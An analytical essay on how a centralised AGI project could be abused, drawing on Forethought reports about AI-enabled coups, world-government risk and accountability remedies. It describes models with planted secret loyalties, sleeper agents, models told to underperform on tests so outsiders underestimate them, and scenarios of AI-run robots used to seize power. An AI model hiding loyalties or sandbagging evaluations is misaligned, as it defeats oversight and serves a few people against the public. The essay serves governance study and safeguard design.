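Strong security protects an AGI project from theft, but it also keeps out people who might notice its leaders abusing it. The danger from those leaders depends partly on how many other projects exist and partly on who inside the project can refuse an order.

### How a single project gathers power

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively oppose merging the Western developers, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies are near the frontier, each has experts who could recognise a rival's malpractice and a commercial reason to publicise it. Competition also pushes companies to sell better models to more people at lower prices. A single project could keep its best model to itself without losing customers, leaving everyone else to deal with the project, or resist it, using weaker AI.

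The project would also grow closer to the president. Any AGI developer would work with the government, but a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to more of the government's resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

Belfield concedes that the allied partnership he proposes could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. He adds that rising costs may leave very few organisations able to train frontier models anyway. If he is right, comparing a merger with today's industry overstates how much the merger would concentrate power.

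AI could also weaken a much older check on leaders, which is that they need other people to carry out their orders. If a president orders something illegal, some of the soldiers, police officers and civil servants involved may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. If AI systems do their work, the president no longer needs their consent. Strikes also lose their force, because the government can do without the strikers.

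None of this proves that a single project would end in tyranny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections would fail. It also points out that spreading powerful AI widely creates its own problems, such as how to monitor it.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation of this kind. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. Such AI could make a coup easier in three ways.

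AI workers might openly obey one person. This could begin innocently if managers train AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because stricter ethical limits would slow the work. Those engineers would then follow unethical instructions that no law forbids, possibly including an instruction to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model.

A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for someone else. An executive might need to corrupt only one generation of models, because that generation would help build the next and could pass on the loyalty. Researchers have already made simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though current versions are fairly easy to detect.

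Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI. A project could lock out most of its employees for security reasons, or replace them, while its leaders kept unrestricted access. If the model was secretly loyal to those leaders, they could tell it to do badly in tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he has these systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect this loyalty. When the president moves towards war, Reeves has robots surround the White House. In another scenario, the president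 and a few officials keep the best hacking tools for themselves, and the president uses them to take over military robots and disband the legislature.

Reeves wouldn't need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. But mature democracies have rarely had military coups, and both scenarios need far more military automation than exists today. Even without robots, a leader could do a lot of damage by using AI to win elections, harass opponents and find loopholes in the constitution.

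A single project would make secret loyalties in AI systems much harder to find. Its staff would know far more than anyone else about how to plant and detect them, so the project would have to audit itself, perhaps with AI systems that were themselves disloyal. If several developers had similar abilities, the government could use one company's AI to check another's and buy military systems from more than one of them.

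Forethought recommends that developers train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, log how staff use them, and let independent auditors examine the weights, data and code. Different teams would control different stages of development. Right after training, the project would also take a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that someone planted during training.

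Access to dangerous abilities requires a compromise, because terrorists could use a weapons-designing model if everyone had it, but the risk of a coup is greatest if only one person has it. Forethought would therefore restrict military abilities, but have several government bodies oversee them and give information to legislators from all major parties. It would share abilities in general strategy much more widely, so that no politician gets far better advice than everyone else.

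### One secret order under seven designs

Suppose the head of a project, with the national leader's backing, orders a few trusted staff to secretly use the newest model against the leader's domestic opponents. The model is to search the opponents' messages for embarrassing material, find pretexts for prosecuting them and write propaganda tailored to individual voters. In the international designs, the national leader is the leader of the country that hosts the main site.

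The times in the table are rough estimates and start when the person or body concerned finds out.

| Design | Who would probably know | Who could refuse | Who could halt it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | The chosen staff and whoever checks the logs | The same people, at the risk of their jobs | Technicians in minutes, if they defy orders; courts or Congress in weeks or months |
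| National laboratory | The same, and perhaps the operator's managers | The operator and its staff | The operator within hours, unless officials take over the site |
| One contractor | Company staff, if the model runs on company servers | The company, if the government lacks its own copy | The company in minutes on its own servers; otherwise as in a state-run project |
| Company consortium | Perhaps staff from several companies | Any company whose people or chips the work needs | A company that still runs the data centre, within hours |
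| Intelsat-type body | The developer's staff, and perhaps allied staff at the data centres | The developer | Allies in minutes with working kill switches, or in weeks by a vote |
| CERN-type body | Staff from several countries | Staff and managers, especially foreigners | Staff in minutes; the council in days or weeks |
| Privately owned company | Some employees, perhaps some directors | Employees and directors | Technicians in minutes; the board or a cloud supplier within days |

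An order to misuse the model is easiest to hide in a state-run project. Hastings-Woodhouse would send warnings about dangerous abilities to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the audit team and the risk monitors. That list would work well for an accident, but in this case the officials work for the leader who approved the order. The CRITIC alert system that she would copy had a similar weakness in 1979, when any government official could write a message but only the National Security Agency could send it on. Her rule that any technician may halt a training run wouldn't help, because the model is already trained. Her board would have binding power over internal use, but could exercise it only over uses it knew about.

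The best chance of exposure is that somebody talks. If each person involved has an independent 5% chance of reporting the order, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That is 92% for 50 people but only 14% for three. If AI did the work of the other 47, most of the protection would be gone, and the project's head would presumably choose the remaining three for loyalty.

The managers of a national laboratory work for a contractor, not the government, and could object that an order falls outside the contract. But the Energy Department grades the contractor and can replace it. If the contractor is a university with a reputation to protect, it might refuse anyway, while a company that depends on federal contracts might not.

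A contractor that runs the model on its own servers could notice misuse and cut off access. If the government has its own copy, the contractor probably can't do either, as Anthropic couldn't once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems. To pass the IAPS test, a government-led project must give the government such a copy, which removes much of the contractor's power to prevent abuse. The model might still refuse abusive requests because of its training, unless the government also had the right to retrain it.

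A consortium's staff would at first have ties to different companies, which would make a leak more likely. After a full merger at one secure site, those ties would weaken and the project would resemble a state-run one. It would also have no outside rival with the expertise to investigate it.

Forethought's Intelsat-type project requires the allies' consent for major deployment decisions, but a leader acting in secret wouldn't ask for it. The promise not to violate other countries' sovereignty wouldn't protect Americans from their own government. Splitting the keys to the model weights wouldn't help if the data centres had already unlocked the weights for ordinary work. The kill switches could stop the model, but allied leaders would first have to find out about the misuse, and then decide that protecting the American opposition's rights justified a shutdown that might also hurt their own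 economies.

A CERN-type laboratory might be harder to misuse because its head answers to a council of many states. The host country's leader would have little to offer or threaten foreign staff with, but could still send in the police. Much depends on how secret the laboratory is. MAGIC's staff would live under surveillance and face prison for revealing secrets, which would deter whistleblowers. Treaty organisations also usually have immunity from national courts, so opponents might be unable to sue the laboratory itself.

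In a private company, the chief executive and the national leader would be working together, so neither side of Bostrom's dual veto would stop them. Their opponents could still buy AI from a rival company, use it to look for signs of the campaign, and sue. This is an advantage of having several developers, but it disappears if one of them gets far ahead.

US rules would give the opponents little help. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force will consider whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes its head, Jay Clayton, as saying in October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". A reporting law would be useful when an AI agent escapes or hackers break in, but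 in this case the company would be reporting to a government whose leader had approved the abuse.

### Formal authority and physical control

Legislatures, courts, inspectors and treaty councils have formal authority over a project, while whoever holds the weights, runs the data centre or can cut its power has physical control. In the state-run project, Congress and the courts have much of the formal authority, but the leader's subordinates have all the physical control.

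Even formal authority to stop misuse can fail when the country's leader is involved. Inspectors general investigate abuses inside federal agencies, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate them. Courts also can act only when someone brings a case, and people who don't know that a government is using AI against them have no reason to sue.

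Some companies and governments have physical control without formal authority. Amazon and Alphabet have no votes in Anthropic, but the company uses their data centres, so they could stop some of its work faster than its voting shareholders could. In an Intelsat-type project, the Netherlands or Japan could lose every vote and still switch off a data centre in its territory, though the data centres in the United States could keep running.

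AI's speed makes the gap more serious. Forethought thinks that advanced AI could do at least a month's thinking in a day. A court that took three weeks to act would give the plotters the equivalent of at least 21 months to plan. Slow institutions can still punish an abuse, but they can prevent one only if somebody is able and willing to shut the machines down at once.

### The world-government argument

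Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility, that the first project to build AGI ends up governing the world. The argument has four steps:

1. If developers can make AGI do what they intend, someone must decide whom it obeys. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle unclear cases and could change the AGI's written principles.
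2. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence, if AI research done by AI speeds up enough.
3. Superintelligence could give the project an overwhelming advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system.
4. The project would then decide what happens to the world, including whether to give any power back.

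The first step may fail even if the technology works, because a project head like Reeves could make the AGI obey him and ignore the board, which would make the outcome worse. Forethought acknowledges that the second and third steps are uncertain. Shortages of chips or data could slow the research, and competitors could catch up. Other countries could also demand a copy of the weights and threaten to go to war or cut off chip-making supplies if the project refused.

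Forethought concludes that if all four steps hold, the project should be government-led, because democracy is the best method people have tried for controlling political power and nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for ruling people. It argues that a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or stop obeying it. If the board stayed in charge, the largest shareholders would ultimately control the world.

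The project should also be multilateral, so that other members can resist if one government becomes authoritarian. This argument is good when the other members have physical control as well as votes, but much weaker if one member has a majority of the votes and enough data centres to continue alone.

Forethought would admit democracies to this coalition and exclude authoritarian states from control. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of citizens approved of being governed by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This is some evidence for being selective, but 31% is still a lot, and citizens' opinions don't show how their governments would behave with superintelligence.

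A second reason for accepting a limited coalition is that it achieves most of the possible increase in representation, if the increase is counted in multiples. Replacing one ruler with 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 10⁸. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have roughly 760 million inhabitants, so including all 8 billion people in the world would multiply the number by only about ten. Counting in multiples is reasonable if the aim is a variety of moral views, since each extra million people adds fewer new ones. But it is a poor measure of fairness, because more than 7 billion people would still have no vote.

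Voting shares would be weighted, because under one vote per country about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The shares would also be fixed, because if votes followed population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. This is one reason to make the arrangement temporary and let people renegotiate it after more thought and with help from AI.

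Countries outside the coalition would get benefits and promises like those in Forethought's Intelsat plan. Otherwise, the prospect of a foreign world government might lead them to steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres.

The biggest objection is that a government-led project may be more likely to become a world government in the first place. Forethought itself thinks a private company is the least likely to do so, because its home government starts with far more force and can step in. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has a 10% chance of coming to rule the world and would then have an 80% chance of becoming an autocracy. A multinational project has a 40% chance of ruling the world, but only a 25% chance of becoming an autocracy if it does. The overall risks are

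0.10 × 0.80 = 8% and 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%.

The better-governed project would be slightly more dangerous.

Forethought expects that a government would take over a successful company anyway, in haste and without allies. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that this happens and the seized project goes on to rule the world, and that autocracy follows in half of those cases. This adds 15 percentage points to the private option's 8% risk, for a total of 23%, and the multinational project then looks much safer. The argument for starting with a government project therefore depends heavily on the probability of a late seizure, which nobody knows.

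Forethought claims only that the possibility of a world government makes its preferred features more desirable, not that they are best all things considered. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* presents Forethought's multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to a US-only one and not necessarily as the ideal path. These limited claims also explain how Forethought can publish both this argument and Davidson and Hadshar's case against a merger.

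### Are companies less accountable?

Private companies could also abuse AGI, and citizens can't vote out a chief executive as they can a president. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that private algorithms already influence who gets credit, jobs and information, and that just five companies control the main foundation models.

A company could also grow too strong for its government to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company with a temporary lead might make it permanent by buying rare minerals, chip materials or the best sites for power plants before others realised their value. In one scenario from the coup report, a company automates its own work, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones and seizes power.

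Companies are less accountable than democratic governments in ordinary times, but they usually lack an army, a police force and the power to classify evidence. A would-be dictator would therefore find it harder to seize power through several competing companies under a strong, independent government than through one state project. This advantage depends on the government acting before any company becomes too powerful for it to control, and on the country's leader not helping that company seize power.

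### Remedies a powerful project might ignore

Davidson and Hadshar have not seen a convincing account of what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. The coup report offers more hope, partly because many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Safeguards that remove easy opportunities could therefore prevent most attempts, even if a determined plotter could get around them. Leaders also don't know in advance who will be able to seize power, so they have reason to support safeguards now.

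The coup report also relies on contracts, since a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. A state-run project has no supplier whose consent it needs. This is a good reason to prefer public-private partnerships over nationalization, as Forethought does, though a contract helps only while the supplier can detect a breach and respond to it.

Davidson sketches a much narrower project. It would do pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. Domestic companies would not race to train larger models, and the project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend the profits on politics.

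However, the project would still need to adapt models for its own safety tests and research. It would have the most capable model and staff who knew how to customise it, and the secret order requires only these. Inspectors could easily miss the work, because adapting a model can take far less compute than pre-training it. The private companies would be a stronger check if they held copies of the weights, because the project could not then cut off their access to the AI.

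Davidson and Hadshar suggest a rule that could achieve this. A leading project would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At fivefold annual growth in training compute, the buyers would be

12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 17 months

behind, or less if one counts better algorithms. They would keep the models they had already bought even if the project later broke the rule. But every buyer would also need strong security, and a gap of this size might still be decisive if AI was improving very quickly.

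A law could also forbid the project from earning money, buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. This would make it harder for the project to build political influence over several years. Banks, broadcasters and auditors could spot many violations because the money has to go to someone outside the project. The ban would not prevent the secret order, which needs only computing time the project already has, and a friendly president could still lobby on the project's behalf.

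Split keys are harder to ignore than a law, since a missing key is a physical obstacle. To prevent misuse by insiders, several independent people would have to approve each sensitive use of the model, not just the initial unlocking of the weights. They would also need to see what the model was doing. The leader might still replace them with loyal people, so some keyholders should be outside his control.

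Expiry dates are the easiest remedy to ignore, because they usually take effect when the project is strongest. Forethought's draft treaty has no penalty for missing its deadline. A better rule would make the foreign data centres shut down unless the allies renewed their permission. If the United States kept the old arrangement going without their permission, it would lose those data centres, which would be a serious loss unless it had already built enough of its own.
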